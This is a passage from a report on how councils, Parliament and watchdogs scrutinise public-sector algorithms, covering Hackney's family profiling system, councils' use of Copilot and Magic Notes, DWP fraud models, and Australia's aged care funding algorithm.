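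The accounts do not rule out influence from councillors. An officer who expects awkward questions may drop a weak system before anyone asks them, and the paperwork would then record only the savings. But none of these five withdrawals meets the test of a changed outcome, which requires the record to connect the change to scrutiny.

### Hackney's Early Help Profiling System

In 2015 Hackney, in east London, began using a more ambitious risk score, the Early Help Profiling System. It was supplied by Xantura, a data company that was also one of the two suppliers on Bristol's contract. According to *Venture Spotlight*, a promotional article by London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, the system combined data from several agencies in a predictive model to find the children most at risk of abuse or neglect. If a family's score passed a threshold, the system sent a caseworker an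 alert and a report.

The aim was to offer help before a crisis. Hackney's head of children's services told the trade magazine Community Care that the system was meant to identify families who might need extra support, in some cases before they had contact with any official agency. The idea is attractive, but it means collecting data on families who have not asked for help and have done nothing wrong.

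London Councils supported the system through an innovation programme it ran with the professional services firm EY. CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System* names Southwark and Thurrock as the other councils testing it. Hackney paid Xantura more than £360,000, of which £91,400 came from the programme. London Councils' Capital Ambition Board approved the programme's funding. Outside funding makes a pilot easier to start and gives a committee that looks for waste in the council's own budget less reason to examine it.

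Hackney Council's payments to Xantura were public, but the Hackney Citizen reported in *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* that the council listed them as "consultancy fees" or "computer licences". A councillor who read every line would not have learned that the council was scoring families. The newspaper also found that the council refused to release details of the system and did not tell people that it was using their data in this way, so the families could not have raised concerns themselves.

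The council ended the pilot in 2019. In Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019), a spokesperson said the data had been more limited than expected and its quality too variable. The system had not produced insights useful enough to justify spending more. The coverage had included concerns about privacy and consent, which a local politician had also raised, but the council did not give those concerns as a reason for ending the pilot.

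The council's account may be true. Four years is a long time for a pilot, but a pilot is meant to allow for rejection, and other places had similar experiences. Los Angeles County tested a child-protection score on old cases in 2014 and found a false positive rate of 95%, presumably meaning that 95 of every 100 alerts were wrong. Illinois dropped a similar tool in 2017 after it overloaded caseworkers with alerts. What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, built its own models and found no evidence that they worked well.

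A scrutiny committee could have asked Hackney much earlier how many of the flagged families were new to social workers, how many of those turned out to need help, and what had happened to similar tools elsewhere. Members would not have needed technical training to ask these questions, or to see that poor answers were a reason to stop. But they would first have had to know that "computer licences" meant a system for scoring families.

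### Systems that nobody cancelled

The main weakness of the count is that nobody knows how many flawed systems stayed in use over the same period, so the 61 cases cannot show what share of their flawed systems public bodies catch. Some of the 61 may not have been flawed. For instance, Sunderland's contract for a data system from the software company Palantir ended after five years, and the researchers could not tell whether the council had rejected the system or had always planned to stop then.

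The count also ends in September 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it includes no generative AI. It misses later withdrawals of older kinds of software too, such as Gedling's in 2021. A newer count using the same method would still miss systems that nobody had written about.

Ealing, in west London, has used risk-based verification since April 2012. A council officer approved its continued use in April 2023, according to Open Council Network's *Risk Based Valuation Policy* (2023). The stated aim was to use staff time efficiently. Perhaps the scheme works better there than it did in North Tyneside, or perhaps nobody has checked how many low-risk claims it rates as high-risk. A list of cancelled systems does not show which explanation is correct.

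## What UK committees are told and what they ask, 2023 to 2026

When a council drops a system before anyone has questioned it, outsiders learn only the reason the council chose to give. Committee papers and minutes are more useful for studying scrutiny because they show what members received, asked and decided.

The recent papers mostly concern generative AI, which writes or summarises text, rather than risk scores. Two products come up repeatedly. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for use in programs such as Word and Teams. Magic Notes, made by the company Beam, records a social worker's conversation with a client and writes it up. A risk score can flag the wrong person, whereas a tool like Magic Notes can leave out something the client said or add something they didn't, and an official may then base a decision on the write-up.

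### What Havering's councillors received

Havering Council's *Magic Notes* (2025) is a slide presentation that officers in the east London borough gave to a scrutiny sub-committee in September 2025. It describes the tool's purpose, cost and data protection in some detail. Fourteen staff had tried Magic Notes for six weeks. By August, 600 staff had access and the council was reporting 22,727 recordings, so the tool was already in wide use when members saw the presentation.

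The tool takes minutes, suggests follow-up actions, including on safeguarding, and drafts two kinds of legally important document. An education, health and care plan sets out the support a council must give a child with special educational needs. A best interests assessment helps to decide whether a care home or hospital may restrict the freedom of someone who cannot consent.

The figures on time and money were the most precise. Staff spent an average of 107.60 minutes on an assessment before Magic Notes and 57.13 minutes with it. The average saving across five types of meeting was 38.62 minutes, but this average is unweighted, so a type of meeting that staff rarely hold counts as much as one they hold every day. Officers did not explain in the slides how they measured the minutes. They also compared £10 for a drafted report with £130 to £240 for a human plan writer. This comparison leaves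 out the time spent checking the draft.

Officers told members much less about accuracy. They listed "more accurate and structured assessments" as a benefit and described the drafts as comparable to human writers' work, but gave no error rate. Staff had said in a survey that the notes could be repetitive, lacked context and needed a full read-through. One practitioner was keener, saying "If we do not keep this after the pilot, I will quit". The council could have measured accuracy during the pilot by having a social worker compare 50 summaries with the recordings and count what was missing or invented.

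Officers were more candid in the slides on bias. They told members that a recent study had found gender bias in some models that summarise social care notes, and listed what Beam was doing about it, including tests based on methods from the London School of Economics and an independent review with Kent County Council. But these tests were still only planned, and hundreds of staff were already using the tool. A member could have asked when the results were due and what the council would do if they were bad.

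Two smaller details also deserved a question. The council keeps the data for 30 days, which protects clients' privacy, but a family who disputes a summary three months later could have no recording to check it against. One bullet point reads "Met Police issue with all AI", and the only explanation is that another organisation was leading on a solution.

### What members asked

Minutes from three other councils show what members did with similar material. Oxford's committee, which had requested the review itself, asked the most searching questions. According to Oxford City Council's *AI Strategy Update*, the cabinet member introducing the strategy urged the committee not to be too prescriptive in its recommendations.

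The committee's chair asked how the council decided where it could use AI, and whether it recorded inaccurate or harmful results. An officer replied that the process for such decisions was still being tested. On mistakes, she said staff were receiving training and some filled in logs of what they had learned and any disadvantages. Another councillor asked about third-party tools, and learned that the council was still developing a process to block them until they were authorised. These answers were useful because they showed that some of the council's controls were not yet fully in place. A natural next step would have been to recommend that all staff report errors and that the committee receive the totals, but the committee made no recommendations.

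Middlesbrough's members asked which tools the council had approved, what it required of suppliers and how it could quantify efficiencies. The first answer was specific, and listed Copilot and Magic Notes among the approved tools. On suppliers, according to Middlesbrough Council's *Artificial Intelligence*, members were told that firms would have to work within the council's requirements, which is circular. On efficiencies, the mayor said that AI was meant to speed up work and not to replace staff, which did not answer the question. The chair also asked how the council would avoid paying outside firms for poor reports written by AI, and was told that supplier checks could cover this.

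In July 2026, members at Bromsgrove District Council concentrated on 22 Copilot licences that cost about £4,000 a year. They asked who had them, whether the council had shared them out fairly, and whether they were good value. An officer replied that productivity was hard to measure because staff used the licences for many different tasks. Some members thought the council was too cautious about AI and mentioned other authorities' chatbots.

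The licences were probably the least risky item in the Bromsgrove presentation. Officers also told members that many suppliers were exploring AI features for their own products. A council that uses a supplier's benefits or housing software could therefore acquire a new scoring tool through an update, without a purchase that a committee would notice. The minutes contain no question about this.

Members understandably ask about money, since councillors deal with budgets all the time and the papers give them plenty of financial detail. Questions about errors depend on someone having counted the errors, and in these three sets of minutes only Oxford's chair asked whether anyone was counting them.

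The papers often mix information with salesmanship. In one report, Hammersmith & Fulham Council acknowledged that large-scale success with AI was still limited among councils, then described the borough as "already leading in this space". Other reports use some of their space to explain the basics. Before a meeting in March, West Bridgford Wire's *New governance model proposed as Nottinghamshire council expands AI use* reported that officers had explained to councillors that AI is a family of tools, not a single technology. These introductions help, but they take up time that is often short. Open Council Network's *Corporate and Communities Overview and Scrutiny Panel* (2026) lists AI as one item at a Worcestershire meeting that also had to cover performance, the budget and the panel's plans for the following year.

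### What the committees decided

| Council | What came to the committee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cornwall | An AI strategy | Supported it and asked officers to work in the committee's changes |
| Neath Port Talbot | An update on Magic Notes and Copilot in adult services | Noted |
| Oxford | An AI strategy | No recommendations |
| Middlesbrough | An update on AI, with the council's AI policy | Noted, with another report due within a year |
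| Bromsgrove | A report on the council's use of AI | Noted |

To "note" a report is simply to acknowledge it. None of the five committees stopped, delayed or limited a tool.

Cornwall's committee came closest to changing an outcome. Open Council Network's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) records that in October 2024 the committee resolved that officers should review its specific changes and incorporate them in the strategy. That may have improved the strategy, but a strategy is only indirectly connected to any particular system. In Middlesbrough, a member suggested several amendments to the AI policy, which the mayor had the power to make. For Neath Port Talbot, Open Council Network's *Update on Implementation of Magic Notes and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records only that members noted the report after scrutiny.

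This is a small sample and not a survey. The UK has several hundred councils, and those whose committees discuss AI at all may well be more open than the rest. Minutes also summarise discussion, so a sharp question may have been recorded only as "comments were noted".

Not every "noted" is a failure. A committee has no reason to halt 22 Copilot licences, and some of these tools may be very good. But most of the committees were hearing about AI that staff were already using, and nobody had asked them to approve or reject anything. Call-in would probably not have helped in Bromsgrove, because £4,000 is far below the threshold for a key decision at most councils.

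### Lewisham

Some councillors receive no report at all. In December 2026 the local news site Salamander News reported that Lewisham, in south-east London, had given all its staff access to Copilot and was running several AI projects without scrutiny by councillors. The council confirmed to the site that it does not report AI activity to councillors, and that no committee oversees AI. It has an AI policy but refused to release it. A group within the IT department approves new projects and may or may not involve other departments, according to Stein (2026), in *Hi, how can I help?*

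Lewisham's scrutiny committee discussed AI that July, but only residents' use of it. Officers reported that people were using AI to write complaints, which had led to more enquiries, and longer ones that referred more often to legislation. About 500 officers help handle these enquiries. Councillors did not hear how staff were using AI to reply.

Stein contrasts Lewisham with neighbouring Southwark, which has published its AI policy, runs a monthly steering group and trains its staff. The two boroughs share an IT service, so the difference probably reflects choices about openness more than technology. But Southwark's arrangements are mostly internal, and a steering group of officials cannot replace questions from councillors.

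Lewisham's committee could request a review, as Oxford's did, and then ask for documents. A good first question would be which projects the IT group has approved, because the answer would give members a list of systems to ask about one by one.

### What surveys reveal about councillors' knowledge

There is little direct evidence of how much councillors understand about AI. In its *State of the sector* survey (2025), the Local Government Association asked councils which kinds of AI they use, but did not test councillors' knowledge. A third of councils replied, and the association warns that the results may not represent the others.

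*AI in local government* (2026) found that councils lacked skills both at the top and throughout their workforces. Senior leaders could be enthusiastic about AI but know little about implementing it, and specialist staff were few and increasingly stretched. This is a problem for scrutiny members, who depend on those leaders and specialists for answers.

In July 2026 the digital team at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government listed training for councillors among the needs raised with it (MHCLG Digital, *From engagement to delivery supporting responsible AI adoption in councils*, 2026). A Middlesbrough councillor had also asked for a session for members. A short test before and after such training, with questions like what "90% accurate" leaves out, would show whether the training worked and would also supply the missing survey.

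### The benefits department's fraud models

The Department for Work and Pensions has recently given Parliament some firmer answers. The department uses a trained model to pick out risky-looking requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. A member of staff then reviews those requests.

The department's top official, Sir Peter Schofield, gave evidence in December 2025 to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. DWP later told the committee by letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. It had identified about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes these as the first public figures on the model's impact.

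The figures are modest, at less than £1.7 million a year, or about £700 at most for each rejected request. The department said its wider improvements in controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud, but a committee deciding whether the model itself is worthwhile can now compare these figures with its cost.

To know how often the model is right, MPs would also need the total number of requests it flagged. The model is very precise if it flagged 8,000 people to find those 7,000, but if it flagged 70,000, nine in ten of them faced a check that found no reason to reject them. Nobody can say how much fraud the model misses, either. The department told the committee that it has no formal programme of random checks on advances, so it infers the amount of fraud from wider statistics. Its estimate for 2024–25 ranged from zero to £60 million.

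Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain the department's fairness analysis of the same model, which was reported in the news in December 2024. Big Issue reports that the department had earlier declined to publish the results of an equalities assessment of its machine learning. The department had found statistically significant differences in the model's results by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had not yet tested for differences by race or sex. It argued that staff, not the model, made the final decisions. This is a reasonable point about who loses money, but a claimant the model unfairly selects still has to wait while staff check the claim.

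MPs had shown interest in bias well before this, but an outside charity obtained the analysis, using a law open to anyone. Big Issue also reports that the department stopped suspending claims automatically. A charity for people in financial hardship welcomed the change and urged the department to make it permanent.

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer submitted a written question, which ministers have to answer, covering nearly everything a committee would want to know. He asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as race or disability. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation",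 and listed other activities against fraud and error, including Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check Universal Credit claims that are at risk of being incorrect.

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review. The department said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants might be at a disadvantage.

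The October answer may have been literally true, because a review is not a fraud investigation and any referral goes through a member of staff. For the same reason, the question would not cover the model for advances. The Dutch tax authority's assurances about second nationality worked in a similar way. Spencer's question depended on the words "referred for investigation", so once the department had rejected that description, it did not have to supply the numbers. The department would have found it harder to avoid the question "Do you use any model to help decide which claims staff look at, for any purpose?"

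The new model will matter more as the reviews expand. Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that the latest Budget had funded another year of the reviews and a wider roll-out to pension credit, according to the UK Parliament transcript. A committee could ask now for a random group of claims to compare with those the model selects, which is much easier to arrange during a test than after a launch. The Dutch government recommended this comparison for its own future models.

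### West Midlands Police and the invented match

In autumn 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence included a reference to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, which scrutinises policing, asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, how this had happened. At a hearing in early January 2026 he said that an officer had found the match through a Google search, and he denied that the force had used AI. Days later he wrote to the committee to correct his account, saying that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, which council committees were hearing about as a way to save time on paperwork. Guildford retired later that month.

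The committee's members noticed a false claim and kept asking where it came from, which did not require knowing how language models produce false statements. Police inspectors were examining the same intelligence at the time, so the committee cannot take all the credit for the correction. The admission came about two months after the match, too late to affect the ban. But without the committee's questions, the false claim might still have been put down to an officer's ordinary mistake with a search engine.

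The force had a data ethics committee, but such bodies usually review planned projects, and this error came from an officer using a general-purpose assistant. Council policies tend to rely on human checking to manage this risk. In this case a human had the chance to check and didn't catch the error, so a committee told that "a person reviews every output" should ask how often those reviewers find something wrong.

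### Bias in police facial recognition

An obvious error gave MPs something to pursue in the West Midlands case, but no such error pointed to the bias in the police's facial recognition searches. These searches use software to compare a photograph of a suspect with custody photographs on a national database. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. At one setting, when the suspect was not in the database, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

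Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee most police forces in England and Wales, should have been among the first to hear about these failures. Their national association said the failures had been known for some time, but nobody had told the communities affected or leading figures in the sector. Individual chief constables may have told their own commissioners, but the association's complaint suggests commissioners as a group did not know.

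In 2024 police leaders raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the change. Where to set the threshold was a political choice, but commissioners missed the decision. They could not object to the reversal without knowing that police leaders had raised the threshold.

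A committee of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, has since written to the mayor's policing office about how it judges whether AI tools are worth the money (*Budget and Performance Committee letter on value for money of AI tools*, 2026). Value for money is a good way for the committee to examine police AI if it counts wrong matches as a cost.

### Which questions produced new facts

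Questions were productive when they sought existing information that an official would have to give or refuse to give, such as which tools the council had approved, how much the model had saved or where the match had come from. Broader questions about safety or compliance mostly produced assurances. Oxford's officers described a "highly secure environment" when asked whether they had considered security, but asking whether they recorded errors exposed a gap.

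A specific question is not always enough. Spencer asked for exact numbers and received none, because the department could reject the description his question relied on. The Public Accounts Committee did better, partly because it could ask about a named model, question an official who had to appear before it, and follow up in writing.

In October 2026, the government gave mixed answers to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had raised concerns about the growing role of Palantir. The company supplies the Federated Data Platform, an NHS system for combining health data. The government gave more details about which engineers can see data through the platform and said it had updated the privacy notices to match, a small change that followed the committee's report. It would not say whether it would use a break clause to leave the contract, and it declined to identify the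 public bodies that still lack basic standards for looking after data, as UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports. The committee has written to the health secretary to ask about the break clause again.

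## Australia's aged care assessment tool: scrutiny after Robodebt

In 2026 Australia's Ombudsman and Senate questioned an automated system that uses fixed rules to decide how much the government will pay for an older person's care at home. Neither had managed to stop Robodebt, another automated system that applied fixed rules to people who depend on the government. A royal commission had since recommended ways to make such systems easier to challenge, so the dispute over the aged care system gives some idea of whether scrutiny had improved.

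### From an assessor's answers to a funding class

Support at Home, the program that subsidises care for older Australians in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025. Using the Integrated Assessment Tool, an assessor visits or phones applicants to ask about their health, mobility and circumstances, and may use any of 11 standard clinical tests. An algorithm turns the answers into one of eight funding classes, and a separate algorithm rates how urgent the case is. When the program began, annual funding ranged from A$10,731 for the lowest class to A$78,106 for the highest, according to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from the care company Mable.

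The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described the funding algorithm in internal papers that it released under freedom of information law. It has three layers:

1. What the person can and cannot do.
2. How well the help they already have meets their needs.
3. "Compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others with the same abilities and help.

Two widowers who can't shower alone would look the same in the first layer, but the second layer would separate them if one has a daughter who helps him every morning.

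The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations, formulas with weights fitted to past cases. The department built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a 2023 trial. Although part of it came from data, the algorithm is still a fixed rule in that the same answers always produce the same class. *Aged care single assessment system*, a note by the national audit office (ANAO) on a possible audit, calls it a "rules-based algorithm". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the department, when asked by a reporter, said it was not aware of anyone using AI to conduct the assessments.

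Assessors can also type notes in free-text boxes. These help them to write a support plan, but the algorithm does not use them.

### How assessors lost the override

In a small 2022 trial, with actors playing the older people, assessors could overrule the algorithm, and early guidance promised that they would keep this power. Officials later told senators that the government decided to remove this power while preparing the 2024–25 budget. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department planned to send out a manual that limited overrides to short-term programs and residential care. The covering message gave moving someone from class 3 to class 4 as an example of what assessors should not do. At the opening rates, that move was worth A$7,731 a year to the older person.

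The department expected assessors to ask how anyone could know that the algorithm would assign the right class, and prepared the answer that it was based on more than 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that had reviewed the trial data for the department, had been much more cautious. It considered whether the data suited a system that would run alongside human funding decisions, and called it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. Whether the system could work without a human decision-maker was outside the review's scope. Taylor Fry also found that some tests, such as the depression scale, were included in fewer than 3% of the trial assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them.

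A senator without training could have understood that the department was using evidence about the quality of its data to answer a question about removing people's judgement.

### Complaints and requests for review

An older person who disagrees with their assigned class has 28 days to ask the department to review it. The department had received 989 requests by early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. It had finalised 606 of the 989.

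| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 59% of the cases it ruled on. A few months earlier, officials had told senators that only 24 of the first 181 completed reviews (13%) led to a different decision.

Neither figure is an error rate. People with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review, which pushes up the share of decisions changed. But the number of requests is tiny compared with the number of completed assessments, which the aged care minister, Sam Rae, put at around 250,000 for the first half of 2026, Aged Care Insite reported. The review figures leave out anyone who received too little, assumed this was normal and never wrote to the department.

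It is also unclear what a successful review corrected. If reviewers had to follow the same rules, they could presumably fix a wrong answer but not a bad formula. The most persuasive complaints concerned the formula. Senator Paul Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away the ability to move (Scarr, in *Senate Speech*). Liao writes that the tool repeatedly failed to identify urgency in people who were deteriorating rapidly. A formula based mainly on what someone can do today would probably make this mistake.

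### Questions in Parliament

Before the program started, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee, which had tried to get the Robodebt legal advice, urged the Inspector-General of Aged Care, a watchdog for the sector, to consider an urgent review of the new assessment system. Its report, *Aged care service delivery*, also asked the Senate to order a further inquiry. The program began on schedule.

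On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the Aged Care Minister, Rae, in Parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", according to Egan's *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026). She complained that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm. Rae replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). His reply was true but did not address clinicians' inability to override the algorithm.

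Later that month, crossbenchers, who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition, wrote to Rae asking when the government would respond to the Senate committee's recommendations (*Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, 2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties also signed an open letter calling on the government to restore human oversight.

Officials gave better answers at a Senate hearing around the start of April, when the independent senator David Pocock asked what the "assessment delegate", the person who formally makes the decision, was for. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* quotes an official's reply: "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". The delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the form properly, and the law then requires the delegate to accept the result. Pocock's question showed that officials'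 frequent reassurance to committees, that a person makes the final decision, can mean little.

Officials also told the hearing that assessors did around 24% of assessments by phone. They could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result, or when the government was first briefed on using an algorithm.

At a later hearing on government spending, senators learned that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch, and that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials also conceded they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. The department's claim to have run a large trial was true of the questions, which it had tried out on thousands of people. It used their answers to design the algorithm, then put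 the algorithm straight into use.

In July the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock backed a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. In August the Senate passed a non-binding motion on the tool. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, by the partner of someone with a brain tumour, the Senate has also passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

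### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, after hundreds of complaints. Critics thought its scope was too narrow. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement by the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, warned that an inquiry into complaints could miss the central issue, the algorithm. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) made the same criticism.

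The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, went well beyond individual complaints. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes these findings:

- The department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.
- The law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they thought a result was clinically inappropriate.
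- Public information did not adequately explain how answers became results. Without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".
- The department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations.

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that a delegate could substitute another decision if the tool's result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

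This report was far tougher than the Ombudsman's April 2017 report, which had described Robodebt's rules as an accurate version of the law. The office had to go further this time. Robodebt broke the law, so a court case could end it, but the aged care rules expressly require the delegate to follow the algorithm, so a claimant would have gained very little by proving that the department had followed them. The obvious remedy was to change the rules.

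The critics were right, however, that the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. A lay scrutiny body might reasonably leave clinical testing to others, but the error rate is the most important number in the dispute, and it is still unknown. A direct way to measure it would be to have two clinicians assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's result. Two are better than one because clinicians also disagree with each other, and a difference between the algorithm and a single clinician might only reflect that.

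A month later, a Senate committee agreed with the Ombudsman on the main point. Its interim report called for clinicians to be able to override the algorithms and for a review of how much older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care.

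The algorithm can't be the only cause of the delays, because about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before assessors lost the power to override it. The average wait outside hospitals was then 53.5 days. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, higher service prices and the payments older people must make.

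### The department's defence

The department's best argument is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors put roughly 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in need, but probably not all of it. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed and that A$4 billion in unspent funds had built up. The department has stressed that aged care money is limited, so a generous assessor in one town may leave less for people elsewhere.

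Consistency is a good reason to use an algorithm, but a weaker reason to forbid exceptions to its results. Assessors still decide what to enter, so if two of them describe the same person differently, the algorithm can put that person in different classes. And an algorithm that underrates an illness will do so for everyone who has it.

Overrides could have helped the department find such faults. Its software already prompts assessors to give a reason when they override a result. If many of those reasons had mentioned motor neurone disease, officials might have noticed the problem before families and charities pointed it out. The department could also have checked whether some assessors were overriding far more often than others, which would have partly addressed the worry about discretion.

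The department also cited its 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. An expert critique in Aged Care Insite argues that errors in the 11 clinical tests add up when the tool combines them, and that no studies show how well such assessments predict the services people go on to use. The lack of studies matters more, because errors in separate tests sometimes cancel out, and only a comparison with what people turned out to need could show whether they do here.

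### What changed

| Date | Change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | A priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease | Every other illness |
| July 2026 | Assessment organisations can have complex cases escalated, under a plan that Rae announced | Assessors still cannot change the class themselves |
| October 2026 | The department published information about the funding algorithm | It is unclear whether outside experts can use it to reproduce results |
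| First half of 2027 | An independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms is due to report | The algorithm remains in use in the meantime |

The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. This appears to be the route Rae announced in July. Rae said the route was for a "small number of circumstances". Cases will go to the "system governor", the new law's title for the head of the department.

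The first two changes only just meet the test of a changed outcome. They limit or alter how the tool treats some people, and Rae introduced the second by saying "We've listened". But ministers were under pressure from several sides, so the changes cannot be credited to any single body. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported in June that the government had quietly begun a rapid review of the tool after older people raised concerns. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) called the July announcement a partial retreat that followed criticism from advocacy groups, care providers and politicians.

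The algorithm information appeared 20 days before the Ombudsman's report. Departments usually see an ombudsman's findings in draft, so the investigation may well have prompted the release, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

The central rule did not change, so an assessor who thinks an older person needs class 5 still has to accept class 4 if the tool assigns it. Even so, this dispute moved much faster than the one over Robodebt, where averaging continued for more than two and a half years after the Ombudsman's first report. Within a year of the aged care launch, the Ombudsman had publicly rejected the department's position, the government had made exceptions, and senators had established who removed the override and when.

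### What became of the Royal Commission's recommendations

The first unmet recommendation, on opening up rules and algorithms, also calls for plain-language explanations and a way to seek review. The second proposes a body to audit automated decisions. The department deserves less blame for the second, since creating a watchdog is a job for the whole government. Officials had not audited the aged care algorithm, and the national audit office lists the assessment system only as something it "could assess".

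Officials knew about the first recommendation before the launch. On 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before assessors lost the override, a staff member wrote in an email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". In the same email, they noted that the rules did not contain the regression equations. The Ombudsman later called the algorithm a "black box". The staff member meant that the equations were simple enough for an expert to check, while the Ombudsman meant that the public could not see how they worked, so the two disagreed less than their words suggest. The department could have resolved the disagreement by publishing the equations in 2025.

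The department blacked out several pages of the same email exchange under the exemption for legal advice. It told assessors that the new limits on overrides rested on "clear legal guidance", and nothing in the released papers contradicts this. But outsiders had to rely on the department's account of the legal advice, as they had with Robodebt.

Other recommendations concerned how officials treat the Ombudsman. They included a legal duty to help with investigations and a further power to obtain information, according to a government document on the website Right to Know. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) reportedly treats these recommendations as implemented. This is compatible with the Ombudsman's findings, because a department can cooperate fully with an investigation into an algorithm it has not properly explained to the public.

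The Ombudsman's work on another system also suggests that the office had changed. In August 2025 it reported on the Targeted Compliance Framework, which can suspend or cancel job seekers' payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that the employment department had helped to develop a change in the law but then failed to carry it into its own processes. This time the office asked whether the system followed the law, which it had avoided asking about Robodebt. *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) reports that the employment department and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, accepted the recommendations. But the government had already paused the cancellations at issue in September 2024, so the report explained a failure that officials had begun to deal with.

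## Registers and impact assessments: do published records change anything?

Australia's health department published information about its aged care funding algorithm eleven months after putting it into use, and by then hundreds of people had complained. Algorithm registers and impact assessments should make such information public much earlier. A register lists the systems a government uses, so a lay scrutiny body can learn from it that a system exists. An impact assessment is a structured review of the harm a system might do, so the body can use it to ask specific questions. But officials usually write both documents about their own systems.

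### What a UK record contains

The UK's register uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021. Each record has two tiers: a short description for the general public, and a more detailed account of how the tool works, who is responsible for it, what part staff play in the decision, how people can appeal, which data the tool uses, and what risks and impact assessments the organisation has to report. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that the government published only the first tier during the pilot phase but now publishes both.

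A detailed record can still become outdated. In 2022 Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published one for DARAT, a tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse. It lists the tool's data sources and 46 risk factors, so a domestic abuse charity could check whether any look like poor predictors of danger. The police also promised in the record to provide an impact assessment before they used the tool. By 2025 they had not added one, and Pi and colleagues knew from other sources, not from the record, that DARAT was on hold.

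Nobody outside the organisation verifies a record, and organisations face no penalty for leaving one out or letting it go out of date. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that, to stay reliable, the register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

### Who has to publish

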